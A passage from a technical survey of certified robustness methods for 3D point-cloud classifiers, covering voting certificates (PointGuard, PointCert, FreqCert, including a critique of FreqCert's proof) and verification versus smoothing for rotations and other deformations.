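Invariance to reordering may help more than rotation invariance. The tight rotation certificate gains so little because noise of σ = 0.05 barely obscures a cloud's orientation. The same noise moves each point by 0.08 on average, which is more than the typical gap of about 0.055 between neighbours when 1,024 random points lie on a sphere of radius 1. It is then often unclear which noisy point came from which original, so the worst case among permutation-invariant classifiers could be much less damaging than a half-space, especially when points slide along a surface. Schuchardt and Günnemann derive no tight certificate for reordering. Computing one would require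 averaging over all 1,024! orderings, and that average is a matrix permanent, for which no efficient exact algorithm is known.

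## Voting over parts of a cloud: PointGuard, PointCert and FreqCert

Gaussian smoothing moves every point of a cloud before each vote. PointGuard, PointCert and FreqCert instead divide the cloud into small groups of points, classify each group and return the most frequent label. An attacker who alters a few points affects only the groups that contain them, however far those points move. PointGuard draws the groups at random, and PointCert assigns points to groups with a hash function. Both guarantee the label against a limited number of added, deleted or modified points. The newer FreqCert groups points by how they respond to vibration-like patterns on the cloud. Its paper claims a certified radius in Frobenius distance, but the proof does not support that claim.

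### PointGuard: random subsets

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies random subsets of $k$ points, drawn without replacement from the cloud's $n$ points. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a subset gets the winning label A, and $p_B$ the highest probability of any other label.

Suppose that an attacker modifies $r$ points. A random subset contains none of them with probability

$$q=\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom nk .$$

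The subsets that avoid the modified points are the same in both clouds, so their labels can't change. In the worst case, all the other subsets switch from A to B. Then $p_A$ falls by $1-q$ and $p_B$ rises by $1-q$, so A still wins if

$$p_A-p_B>2(1-q).$$

A random subset of 16 points from a cloud of 2,048 avoids all 30 modified points with probability 0.789. The label is therefore safe if $p_A$ exceeds $p_B$ by more than 0.42. If only two labels get votes, label A needs about 71% of the votes.

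Deletion is easier to certify because it removes subsets without creating new ones. Addition creates new subsets, but subsets drawn entirely from the original points keep their labels. The table gives the condition for each attack, the gap needed for 30 points, and the largest number of points that PointGuard could certify if 10,000 sampled subsets all got the same label.

| Attack on $r$ points | Gap $p_A-p_B$ must exceed | Gap for 30 points | Largest certifiable $r$ |
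|---|---|---|---|
| Modify | $2(1-q)$ | 0.42 | 86 |
| Add | $\binom{n+r}{k}/\binom nk-1$ | 0.26 | 90 |
| Delete | $1-q$ | 0.21 | 634 |

The last column is finite because PointGuard, like Gaussian smoothing, estimates the probabilities from samples. Liu and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds with a total error probability of 0.0001 per cloud, divided equally among the classes. They also prove that no method can certify more points from these probabilities alone, because for some base classifier with the same probabilities, the label would change if one more point were changed.

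PointGuard's base classifier can be any network, but it has to recognise an object from 16 points. Training it on random subsets instead of full clouds greatly improves the certificates. DGCNN also has to be modified, because it normally uses 20 neighbours for each point and a subset has only 16 points. Uniform sampling does not depend on the order of the points, so PointGuard preserves the permutation invariance of its base classifier.

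Liu and colleagues report that PointGuard, using PointNet on ModelNet40, has a certified accuracy of 69.7% against 30 modified points, while an attack with the same budget reduced the undefended PointNet to 0%. Against deletion of 50, 100 and 150 points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. These lower bounds are only three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's accuracy under one deletion attack, which was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7%.

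### PointCert: groups chosen by a hash function

PointGuard's guarantee can fail if the sampled subsets are unrepresentative. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes this risk by assigning every point to exactly one of $m$ groups. It writes the point's coordinates as a string, hashes the string with MD5, and uses the remainder after division by $m$ as the group number. The assignment depends only on the point's own coordinates, so reordering the cloud or altering other points does not change it.

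The base classifier labels every non-empty group. Let A get $M_A$ votes and the runner-up B get $M_B$. An added or deleted point affects one group. That group's vote can switch from A to B, which reduces the gap by 2. A modified point can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so it can reduce the gap by 4. The label therefore survives any attack on up to

$$t=\Big\lfloor\frac{M_A-M_B-e}{2\tau}\Big\rfloor$$

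points, where $\tau$ is 1 for addition or deletion and 2 for modification or a mixture of attacks. Ties go to the label with the lower number, so $e$ is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the runner-up to be the label with the largest value of $M_B+e$.

If a chair's points fall into 400 groups, and "chair" gets 343 votes and the runner-up gets 40, the gap is 303. The label is then safe against 151 added or deleted points, or 75 modified ones. This certificate involves no sampling and has no error probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is tight, meaning that for an arbitrary base classifier, one more altered point could be enough to change the label.

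Increasing the number of groups, $m$, reduces the share of the votes that each altered point affects, but it also leaves fewer points in each group, which makes the groups harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues use 400 groups for clouds of 10,000 points, or about 25 points per group, and classify a cloud in less than 0.51 seconds. MD5 works better than a simpler hash based on the average coordinate because it produces groups of more equal size.

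As with PointGuard, the base classifier should be trained on small groups. A user who can't retrain it can put in front of it a point-completion network, which rebuilds a full cloud from each group. This gave better certificates than using the standard classifier directly, but worse ones than training on groups.

### How the choice of subset size affects the comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared PointCert with PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing on ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points. They set $k=256$ for PointGuard and σ = 0.25 for Gaussian smoothing so that all three methods had similar accuracy without an attack. With up to 50 perturbed points, PointCert reached a certified accuracy of 79%, while the other two methods reached 0%.

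PointGuard's result is zero because it uses subsets of $k=256$ points. A subset of that size avoids all 50 modified points with a probability of 27%, but the certificate requires more than 50%. Even with unanimous votes, PointGuard could not certify more than 26 modified points. With subsets of 25 points, the average size of PointCert's groups, the probability would be 88%. A gap of 0.24 between the label probabilities would then be enough to certify 50 modified points, whereas PointCert requires a gap of 200 out of 400 votes, or 0.5.

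Small subsets should therefore suit PointGuard well. Zhang and colleagues tested them and found that PointGuard tolerated more altered points but was much less accurate without an attack. They attribute the lower accuracy to the sampled probability bounds, but these can explain only part of it, because with 10,000 subsets, sampling lowers the estimated share of the winning label by at most about 0.023. A random subset of 25 points should also be much like a hashed group of 25 as input to the classifier, and Liu and colleagues certified 69.7% of their clouds with subsets of only 16. Differences in training may explain the rest of the lost accuracy.

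PointCert's advantage in certainty does not depend on $k$. Fixing PointGuard's random seed would make its votes deterministic, but a single added point could then affect every subset in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues tested this version and found its certified accuracy was low.

PointGuard was more accurate than PointCert under actual deletion attacks. After an attacker deletes thousands of points, PointCert's groups contain far fewer points than the base classifier normally receives, while PointGuard can still draw subsets of the usual size.

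### Converting a Gaussian radius into a number of points

To include Gaussian smoothing in these comparisons, both papers convert its radius into a number of modified points. Suppose that the smoothed label is safe for every shift of Frobenius size below δ, and that no point can move farther than λ. Moving $r$ points then produces a shift of size at most $\lambda\sqrt r$, so the certificate covers

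$$r=\Big\lfloor\frac{\delta^2}{\lambda^2}\Big\rfloor$$

points, apart from the borderline case in which $\lambda\sqrt r$ equals δ. For ModelNet40, both papers use $\lambda=2\sqrt3\approx3.46$, the diagonal of a cube with edges of length 2. Certifying even one point therefore requires a radius of 3.46, and certifying 30 requires 19.0.

Liu and colleagues report 0% certified accuracy for Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 at 30 modified points. This result was inevitable if smoothing used the same 10,000 samples and error probability of 0.0001 as PointGuard, because its radius then can't exceed 1.56, even when every vote agrees. That radius converts to $\lfloor1.56^2/12\rfloor=0$ certified points for any cloud and any network. Certifying one point at σ = 0.5 would take more than 4 trillion unanimous samples. With the σ = 0.25 used in the PointCert comparison, the largest possible radius is 0.78.

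A less pessimistic conversion would not help, because even if attackers had to keep every point inside a sphere of radius 1, λ would be 2, still above 1.56. The more general radius formula in *Position* (2025), which also uses the runner-up's share of the votes, has the same upper limit when all votes agree.

Liu and colleagues conclude that subsampling outperforms additive noise for provably robust point-cloud classifiers, but their experiment supports this only for budgets counted in points. When these budgets are converted to Frobenius radii, PointGuard and PointCert certify a radius of zero, because any Frobenius ball, however small, contains clouds in which every point has moved, and a budget of 30 points covers none of these.

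For a cloud of 2,048 points, the table compares the budget given by a Gaussian radius of 0.45 with the budget given by a voting certificate for 30 modified points.

| Attack | Frobenius size | Altered points | Gaussian certificate | Voting certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves 0.005 | 0.23 | 2,048 | holds | does not apply |
| One point moves 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | holds | holds |
| 30 points move 0.5 each | 2.74 | 30 | does not apply | holds |
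| The attacker adds 30 points | undefined | 30 | does not apply | holds for PointGuard and PointCert |

The Frobenius norm adds up squared distances, so many tiny shifts add little to it and a few long ones add a lot. A count of altered points treats a shift of 0.001 the same as a shift across the whole object. Voting is therefore better against an attacker who can insert a few false points into a scan. Gaussian noise is better against small errors in every measurement, or against attacks that shift the whole cloud slightly, such as the one by Xiang and colleagues.

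PointCert assigns each point to a group by hashing its coordinates, so changing the last stored digit of one coordinate usually moves the point to a different group. If the scanner measures the same object again with slightly different errors, nearly all the groups change. The vote may well come out the same, because the new groups are again roughly random samples of the object, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

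### FreqCert: groups by graph frequency

In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen try to make voting work when every point shifts slightly. Their method, FreqCert, connects each point to its nearest neighbours and weights the edge between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ by $e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}$. It then computes the graph Laplacian, a matrix with the total weight of each point's edges on the diagonal and the negative edge weights elsewhere.

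Each eigenvector of the Laplacian assigns a value to every point. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues have higher frequencies, meaning their values change more quickly across the object. FreqCert keeps the first $K=128$ eigenvectors, numbered by frequency from 0 to 127. A point's dominant frequency is the number of the eigenvector with the largest squared value at that point.

FreqCert divides the frequencies into 32 bands and draws a group of 128 points for each, favouring points whose dominant frequency is close to the band's centre. The groups overlap, and a base classifier trained on such groups labels each one. FreqCert then takes a vote over the 32 labels.

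Let $g_i$ be the distance from point $i$'s dominant frequency to the nearest band centre, and let $\Delta\lambda$ be the gap between eigenvalues at position $K$. The argument for the certified radius has three steps:

1. The squared value, or energy, at a point's dominant frequency exceeds its energy at every other frequency by at least $g_i\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt K)$.
2. Moving the point a distance $d$ changes each energy by at most $2d+d^2$. The dominant frequency therefore stays the same if $d$ is below $g_i\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt K)$.
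3. If each point belongs to at most κ groups, changing the dominant frequencies of $p=\lfloor15/\kappa\rfloor$ points affects at most 15 of the 32 votes, which leaves a majority. A successful attack must therefore change at least $p+1$ points.

Adding up the smallest shifts that could change $p+1$ points gives the stated radius,

$$R^*=\frac{\Delta\lambda\sqrt K}{8}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{p+1}g_{(i)}^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

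where $g_{(1)}\le g_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the distances $g_i$ in increasing order.

### The graph changes when points move

The proof does not account for changes in the graph. Moving points changes the edge weights and can change which points are neighbours, but the second step of the proof uses the same eigenvectors before and after the attack, and no later step corrects for this.

The omission affects the quantity that the proof is meant to control. In the algorithm, the energy of a point is the squared entry of an eigenvector, which depends on the coordinates only through the graph, so if the graph were fixed, no shift could change any dominant frequency. The proof instead multiplies each eigenvector by the point's coordinates. This product is undefined, because an eigenvector has one entry per point in the cloud and a point has only three coordinates.

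Changes in the graph can be abrupt. For example, if five points lie on a line at 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, and each is connected to its nearest neighbour, the middle point is at distance 1 from both the second and the fourth. An arbitrarily small shift to the left connects it to the left pair, and one to the right connects it to the right pair. Moving from one of these positions to the other removes an edge of weight $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ on one side and adds one on the other, and some eigenvectors change completely.

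Real clouds have many such near ties, which also affect DGCNN's neighbour lists. If 1,024 random points lie on a sphere of radius 1, the edge between a point and its twentieth neighbour typically has a weight of 0.92. The largest radius that FreqCert reports with its standard settings is about 0.12. A perturbation of that size applied to a single point could move it twice the typical distance between nearest neighbours, enough to replace several of its 20 nearest neighbours.

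A valid proof would have to bound the change in the Laplacian and then the resulting change in the eigenvectors. The standard tool, the Davis–Kahan theorem, needs a gap between each eigenvalue and its neighbours. FreqCert's formula contains only the gap at position $K$, which helps control the first $K$ eigenvectors as a set but not individually. Symmetrical objects such as round vases are likely to have nearly equal eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors can rotate into one another after a tiny shift.

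### The votes can change even if the groups do not

Fixing the graph argument would not be enough, because the proof does not bound how the base classifier's output changes when points move. It assumes that a group keeps its label as long as it contains the same points, even if all of them have moved.

A flat disc of points at height 0 gives a counterexample. If the base classifier returns "table" when the average height of a group is at most 0 and "chair" otherwise, all 32 groups vote for "table". Lifting the whole disc by any tiny amount leaves every distance between points unchanged, so the graph, the eigenvectors and the dominant frequencies stay the same. With the same random draws, the groups also contain the same points, but all 32 votes switch to "chair". Any positive radius that FreqCert certified for this cloud would therefore be false.

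PointGuard and PointCert avoid this problem because their unaffected groups contain exactly the same points at the same positions. Under a small shift of the whole cloud, FreqCert has no unaffected groups. It would need a second certificate, such as one from a verifier or from Gaussian smoothing, to show that the shift leaves each group's label unchanged.

The formula also leaves out the vote margin. It allows 15 votes to change regardless of whether the winning label had 32 votes or 17. If it had 17, losing two to a runner-up with 15 would change the result. PointCert's formula includes the margin for this reason.

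### Errors in the printed radius

The formula also does not match its own proof. The thresholds in the second step have $\sqrt K$ in the denominator, but the final formula has it in the numerator. With $K=128$, the stated radius is 64 times the one the thresholds support. The second step also relies on $2x+x^2$ being smaller than $x/2$, which is false for every positive $x$.

The distances $g_i$ cause a different problem. With 128 frequencies and 32 bands, the band centres are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 126. A point whose dominant frequency is at a centre should be the safest, but it has $g_i=0$. The sum contains at most the 16 smallest values, so $R^*$ is zero if at least 16 of the 1,024 points have such a frequency. A quarter of all frequencies are band centres, so nearly every cloud should have that many.

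The reported radii are not zero, so the experiments probably used a different definition. Zhou, Wang and Chen describe $g_i$ in words as the distance to the centre of any *other* band, which would be positive, but their printed formula and proof both include the point's own band.

FreqCert's groups can overlap. The weights it uses to draw points are never exactly zero, so any point can in principle appear in all 32 groups. In that case κ is 32 and $p$ is 0, so the guarantee does not cover a change in even one point's dominant frequency.

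### Reported results by backbone

On ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, Zhou, Wang and Chen report certified accuracy above zero up to a Frobenius size of about 0.12, with DGCNN as the base classifier. PointNet's certified accuracy is typically less than two percentage points lower and reaches zero at about the same size. They take this as evidence that the method is largely independent of the architecture. But the radius formula does not depend on the network, so changing the base classifier can affect which clouds get the correct label but not their radii.

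Their Gaussian baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02. At its noise level of σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.02 requires a vote share of only 51.6%, so the base classifier recognised hardly any noisy clouds. They do not mention training it on noisy data. Schuchardt and colleagues, who did train on noise, certified far larger distances with DGCNN at half that noise level. The baseline therefore probably failed because of its noise level and training rather than a limit of Gaussian smoothing.

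The paper also measures accuracy under two attacks of Frobenius size 1.25: PGD and AdvPC, which was designed for point clouds. It compares FreqCert with DUP-Net and with IF-Defense, which projects the points onto a reconstructed surface. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGD first and AdvPC second.

| Backbone | FreqCert | IF-Defense | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 78.9 / 69.4 | 74.1 / 69.3 | 74.8 / 68.9 |
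| DGCNN | 74.8 / 71.7 | 70.6 / 64.7 | 68.6 / 67.0 |
| CurveNet | 70.5 / 73.3 | 69.6 / 57.9 | 69.2 / 68.4 |

FreqCert has the highest accuracy in every comparison, though its lead with PointNet under AdvPC is only 0.1 percentage points. The attacks seem to have been weak, since DUP-Net keeps at least 67% accuracy against them even though the adaptive attack by Sun and colleagues had broken it completely. FreqCert's figures may also be too high, since the paper does not describe an attack adapted to the method's grouping and voting.

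On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scanned objects in 15 categories, FreqCert again had higher certified and measured accuracy than the Gaussian baseline at every perturbation size. Its accuracy fell faster than on ModelNet40, which Zhou, Wang and Chen attribute to noise, missing parts and misalignment in the scans. They don't report results separately for each backbone. They describe the experiments as using the dataset variant with cluttered backgrounds, but in the results caption they give the variant without backgrounds.

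The conference version, published in March 2026, contains the same theorems and radius formula and refers readers to the longer version for the proofs. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published reply or correction, and no other new certificate based on voting over parts of a cloud. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reviewed certified defences in July and named only PointGuard.

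## Rotations and other deformations: both families on the same task

A rotation moves every point of a cloud, but a single angle determines where they all go. Other deformations also have only a few parameters, and researchers have compared a verifier directly with smoothing on such deformations. The table shows where four of them move the point (x, y, z), with z as the vertical axis.

| Deformation | New position |
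|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | $(x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\ x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta,\ z)$ |
| Twisting | the same, with $\theta z$ in place of $\theta$ |
| Shearing | $(x+\theta_1z,\ y+\theta_2z,\ z)$ |
| Tapering | $(x(1+\theta z),\ y(1+\theta z),\ z)$ |

A certificate for such a deformation guarantees the label for every parameter value in a range, for example all angles within ±20°.

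### 3DCertify's Taylor bound

As the angle θ changes, each coordinate of a rotating point follows a curve. 3DCertify encloses the curve between two parallel lines in θ, and the network verifier then substitutes back to the angle instead of stopping at the coordinates. Lorenz and colleagues get the lines from a first-order Taylor approximation. If $f$ is one coordinate and $t$ the middle of the range, then

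$$f(\theta)=f(t)+(\theta-t)f'(t)+\tfrac12(\theta-t)^2f''(\xi)$$

for some ξ between $t$ and θ. The first two terms are a straight line. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for the last term, and adding each limit to the line gives the two bounds.

Their example rotates the point (1, 1, 1) by up to 90° either way. Its x-coordinate is $\cos\theta-\sin\theta$, the linear approximation is $1-\theta$, and the error term is $\tfrac12\theta^2(\sin\xi-\cos\xi)$. Over this range the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and the sine between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the expression in brackets between −2 and 1. Since θ² is at most π²/4, the error lies between −2.47 and 1.23. Adding this to the linear approximation bounds the coordinate between −3.04 and 3.80, while its true range is −1 to 1.41.

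Such bounds are useless for a range of 180°, but the error shrinks with the square of the range. For rotations of ±1°, the two lines are less than 0.0002 apart. Shearing has no error term, because the new coordinates are linear in the parameters.

3DCertify offers a second way to compute the lines, DeepG3D, which adapts the image tool DeepG to point clouds. As Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified geometric robustness*, DeepG fits a line to the curve at sampled parameter values, bounds how fast the gap between the two can change, and then shifts the line far enough to be valid between the samples too.

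DeepG3D's linear bounds are slightly tighter for some combinations of deformations but take much longer to compute. For a twist, a taper and a rotation together, DeepG3D takes 65 seconds per cloud and the Taylor bound takes 65 milliseconds, yet both certify 5.4% of the clouds. These times must cover only the bounds on the input, because bounding the network takes at least 56 seconds per cloud. The thousandfold speed-up therefore cuts the total time by only about half, although Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the faster method could suit real-time use.

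### Splitting the range of angles

Lorenz and colleagues certify large rotations by dividing the range of each angle into 2° pieces and verifying every combination separately. If every combination passes, the label is certified over the whole range. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified 64-point clouds that they certified with the Taylor bound.

| Rotation axes | Range of each angle | Pieces to verify | Certified (%) |
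|---|---|---|---|
| One (vertical) | ±20° | 20 | 96.7 |
| One (vertical) | ±60° | 60 | 95.7 |
| Two | ±5° | 25 | 89.1 |
| Two | ±10° | 100 | 73.9 |
| Three | ±2° | 8 | 69.6 |
| Three | ±5° | 125 | 58.7 |

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of axes. At ±60°, going from one axis to three would raise it from 60 to 216,000. 3DCertify takes 76 seconds per piece with its usual max-pool groups of eight, so one cloud would take about 190 days.

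Splitting matters far more than the choice between Taylor and DeepG3D. In another experiment, apparently without splitting, both methods certified only 8.7% of the clouds at ±1.5° about three axes.

Training also partly explains the high figures for the vertical axis. Lorenz and colleagues trained their PointNets on clouds randomly rotated about that axis, but not the other two.

### TPC: noise on the parameters

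Schuchardt and Günnemann found that smoothing with noise on the coordinates fails even for small rotations. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) avoids this by adding the noise to the parameters of the deformation. For rotation about the vertical axis, it turns the cloud by many random angles and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions.

If an attacker turns the cloud by α and the noise then turns it by $e$, the network receives the original cloud turned by $\alpha+e$. The attack therefore only moves the centre of a one-dimensional normal distribution, and the ordinary smoothing theorem guarantees the label for

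$$|\alpha|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 20° and a vote share of at least 0.96, the certified angle is 35°, whatever the number of points.

TPC calls a deformation additive if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with the sum of the parameters. Rotation about a fixed axis, shearing and twisting are additive, and so is a twist combined with a rotation about the same axis. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had already smoothed over rotations of point clouds to certify networks that label the parts of an object, but it had not trained the networks to handle rotations, and their accuracy fell quickly.

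### Deformations whose parameters do not add up

Tapering is not additive. Tapering by α and then by $e$ multiplies the horizontal coordinates by

$$(1+\alpha z)(1+ez)=1+(\alpha+e)z+\alpha e z^2,$$

and the last term means that the result is no longer a taper. Chu and colleagues therefore return to noise on the coordinates, but certify many tapered copies of the cloud instead of only the original. They divide the range from $-R$ to $R$ into $M$ equal steps. For a cloud inside the unit sphere, every taper in the range is then within a Frobenius distance of

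$$\frac{R\sqrt N}{2M}$$

of one of the $M+1$ copies. If each copy has a certified radius at least this large, the certified balls together cover the whole range. For tapers of up to 0.2 and a radius of 0.1 per copy, a cloud of 64 points needs 9 copies and a cloud of 1,024 points needs 33.

Rotations about arbitrary axes need the same approach. Two such rotations always combine into a third, but their parameters do not simply add, and Chu and colleagues found the resulting noise distribution too complicated to use. They sample rotations instead, which takes many samples because an axis and an angle together have three dimensions. Under their published condition, certifying a typical 64-point cloud for all rotations of up to 10° takes roughly 10,000 rotated copies if each has a radius of 0.1. They use 10,000 votes per copy, so this requires about 100 million runs of the network.

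The running times reported for TPC do not include this work. They range from 3.1 milliseconds per cloud for rotation about the vertical axis to 10.6 for tapering, with 9.6 for general rotation. No GPU could run PointNet 100 million times in 9.6 milliseconds. Chu and colleagues call these figures inference times and give no separate times for certification.

General linear maps, which include stretching and shearing in any direction, are not additive either. TPC can still smooth over them directly by adding noise to the nine entries of the matrix, because it can bound how much an attack changes the spread of that noise.

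### 3DeformRS and a gap in its guarantee

Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *3DeformRS*, also put the noise on the parameters. They use Gaussian noise for most deformations and uniform noise for rotations. If the random angles are spread evenly between −λ and λ, a turn by δ replaces only a fraction δ/2λ of them. The winning label can lose at most that share of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most that share, so the label is safe for

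$$\delta<\lambda(p_A-p_B).$$

This is stricter than necessary when the noise covers the full circle. Rotating the cloud then leaves the distribution of angles unchanged, so the vote is the same at every angle and no rotation can change a clear winner.

3DeformRS applies the same theorem to deformations that are not additive, where the guarantee fails. The theorem concerns the original cloud, deformed once with the parameter $\delta+e$. A deployed classifier instead receives a cloud that the attacker has already deformed by $\delta$, and deforms it again by $e$. The two procedures give the same cloud for rotation about one axis, shearing, twisting and translation, but not for tapering, affine maps or rotation about several axes.

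A contrived classifier shows that this can make a certificate false. Suppose it returns "chair" for every tapered copy of one chair and "table" for everything else. All noisy copies of the original chair are tapers of it, so every vote is for "chair" and the certified radius is large. If an attacker tapers the chair slightly, the noise tapers it a second time. The $z^2$ term then puts almost every copy outside the family of tapers, so the majority vote changes to "table".

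Ordinary networks are unlikely to behave like this, and the extra term is small for small deformations. But the published radii for tapering, affine maps and multi-axis rotation, which account for five of the ten deformations tested, are not proofs about the deployed classifier. TPC avoids this problem by using sampled copies.

### TPC against 3DCertify

The next table compares TPC with the DeepG3D version of 3DCertify on 64-point PointNets. The two ratio columns have different denominators. 3DCertify's ratio is the share of correctly classified clouds that are certified, whereas Chu and colleagues define TPC's as the share of all clouds whose predicted label is certified, even if that label is wrong.

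| Deformation | Range | Ratio, TPC (%) | Ratio, DeepG3D (%) | Accuracy, TPC (%) | Accuracy, DeepG3D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±20° | 99.0 | 96.7 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±60° | 98.1 | 95.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| Rotation, three axes | ±2° | 92.6 | 72.8 | 81.4 | 61.6 |
| Rotation, three axes | ±5° | 79.5 | 58.7 | 69.2 | 49.6 |
| Shearing | 0.03 | 98.6 | 70.7 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
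| Twisting | ±20° | 100.0 | 23.9 | 83.8 | 20.3 |
| Tapering | ±0.1 | 95.2 | 81.5 | 78.1 | 69.0 |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 93.3 | 28.3 | 76.5 | 23.9 |
| Twisting and rotation | ±20°, ±1° | 96.5 | 16.3 | 78.9 | 13.8 |
| Twisting, tapering and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 68.7 | 5.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 |

TPC is ahead in every row, but the networks differ. Chu and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each deformation, using deformed examples and a penalty on inconsistent predictions. Lorenz and colleagues used PointNets trained with only one deformation, rotation about the vertical axis, and the two methods' results are closest for that deformation.

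The verifier's settings also differ between rows. Its rotation results use 2° pieces, while its results for the other deformations appear to come from experiments without splitting. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues call extra pieces a very effective way to gain precision, and warn that a fair comparison of such tools depends on these settings. A twist of ±20° has one parameter, so splitting it into 20 pieces would take no more computation than splitting a rotation. Inside the unit sphere, a twist also never turns a point further than a rotation by the same angle. The gap of 100.0% to 23.9%, the largest in the table for a single deformation, is therefore weak evidence of what the verifier could achieve.

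Rotation about three axes is a better test because here the verifier split the range. TPC leads by about 20 percentage points, and it certifies a larger set of rotations than the table requires. It is unknown how much of this lead comes from TPC's training.

In the accuracy columns, the verifier's figures come from Chu and colleagues, who multiplied its published ratios by about 0.846. But the percentages that Lorenz and colleagues report are possible only if 92 of their 100 test clouds were correctly classified. On that sample, the verifier's certified accuracy at ±20° about the vertical axis was 89% rather than 81.8%, and 89% is higher than TPC's 84.2%. The sample was probably easier than average, so this does not show that the verifier is better, but a lead of two or three points for TPC is not meaningful either.

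TPC also reports certified accuracy for much larger deformations: 81.3% for all rotations about the vertical axis, 64.3% for twists of ±180° and 55.5% for rotations of up to 15° about any axis. Chu and colleagues say the verifier cannot scale to these settings. However, they took the verifier's figures from the 3DCertify paper, so a missing figure means only that Lorenz and colleagues did not report one. A full turn about the vertical axis needs 180 pieces, three times as many as ±60°.

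### The same weights on larger clouds

To remove the difference in training, Pérez and colleagues used 3DCertify's own PointNets. For rotations of ±3° about the vertical axis, 3DeformRS certified at least 97.6% of the correctly classified clouds at every size from 16 to 1,024 points. 3DCertify's share fell from 97.5% at 16 points to 37.1% at 1,024.

The verifier again ran without splitting, although ±3° would need only three pieces. At 64 points, its split run certified 96.7% for ±20°, which includes ±3°, about one cloud fewer than the 97.8% of 3DeformRS. Neither paper reports a split run for classification at 1,024 points, so it is unclear how much of the much larger gap there would remain with splitting. Lorenz and colleagues did certify 95.5% of the points for ±5° when a PointNet labelled the parts of 1,024-point objects, which is encouraging for the verifier, but that network pools only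 128 features instead of 1,024.

With its own networks, TPC's certified accuracy for ±3° rises from 87.4% at 128 points to 90.5% at 1,024 points. Chu and colleagues attribute the rise to more accurate base networks. The verifier can also handle these cloud sizes, but with looser bounds.

The figures for 3DeformRS are somewhat optimistic. Pérez and colleagues tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the largest radius for each cloud. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so the figures do not describe any single classifier. A deployed system would have to fix the level in advance, because choosing it from the input would let an attacker influence the choice. Testing 18 levels with an error probability of 0.1% each also raises the total error probability to up to 1.8% per cloud. For small rotations about the vertical axis, one well-chosen level would probably do almost as well.

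Smoothing is clearly faster. On a CPU, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds to certify the 64-point network for rotations of ±1° about one axis, and up to 89,000 seconds for ±10°. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level whatever the angle, or 7.4 seconds on a GPU. Even if it ran all 18 noise levels, 3DeformRS would be about 18 to 120 times as fast as 3DCertify on the same CPU.

### Results on four architectures

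Smoothing over parameters works for networks that no verifier covers. Pérez and colleagues tested four architectures on clouds of 1,024 points, with 1,000 votes per certificate. The table gives average certified radii for four of the additive deformations, with rotation in radians. The last column shows the rotation results on ScanObjectNN, the dataset of real scans.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Rotation, vertical axis | Twisting | Shearing | Translation | Rotation, real scans |
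|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9 | 2.64 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| PointNet++ | 90.0 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| DGCNN | 90.0 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| CurveNet | 93.8 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 1.32 | 0.51 |

PointNet's 2.64 radians is 84% of π, the largest angle that matters. PointNet classifies only 85.9% of the clouds correctly, so it must recognise almost all of these at nearly any angle. On ModelNet40, PointNet had trained on random rotations about the vertical axis, CurveNet on random scalings and shifts, and the other two on unaltered clouds, so this result is not an advantage of PointNet's architecture. On the real scans, where PointNet trained without rotations, it has the smallest radius of the four.

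The table therefore cannot rank the architectures, but it does show how much training matters. In a further experiment that supports this, Pérez and colleagues retrained PointNet++ and DGCNN on deformed clouds, which improved most of the certificates and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Training on twists also helped against rotations.

Chu and colleagues also tested CurveNet, and it beat PointNet on every deformation they list. CurveNet's certified accuracy was 85.4% against PointNet's 81.3% for all rotations about the vertical axis, 86.2% against 64.3% for twists of ±180°, and 88.6% against 76.5% for tapers of ±0.2. The PointNet results are for 64-point clouds. Chu and colleagues do not give the cloud size for CurveNet, so some of its lead may come from denser clouds.

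Later work extends such certificates beyond single objects. *COMMIT* (2024) aims to certify that systems combining a camera with lidar still detect the car ahead when it is rotated or shifted.

### Why these certificates do not cover independent shifts

Rotating a cloud of N points about one axis traces a closed curve in 3N-dimensional space. A rotation certificate covers that curve but need not cover clouds near it. For example, a classifier might return "chair" if a cloud's highest point is at a height of 0.9 or less, and "table" otherwise. Rotation about the vertical axis doesn't change any heights, so the label stays the same at every angle. But if the highest point is at exactly 0.9, raising it by any amount changes the label.

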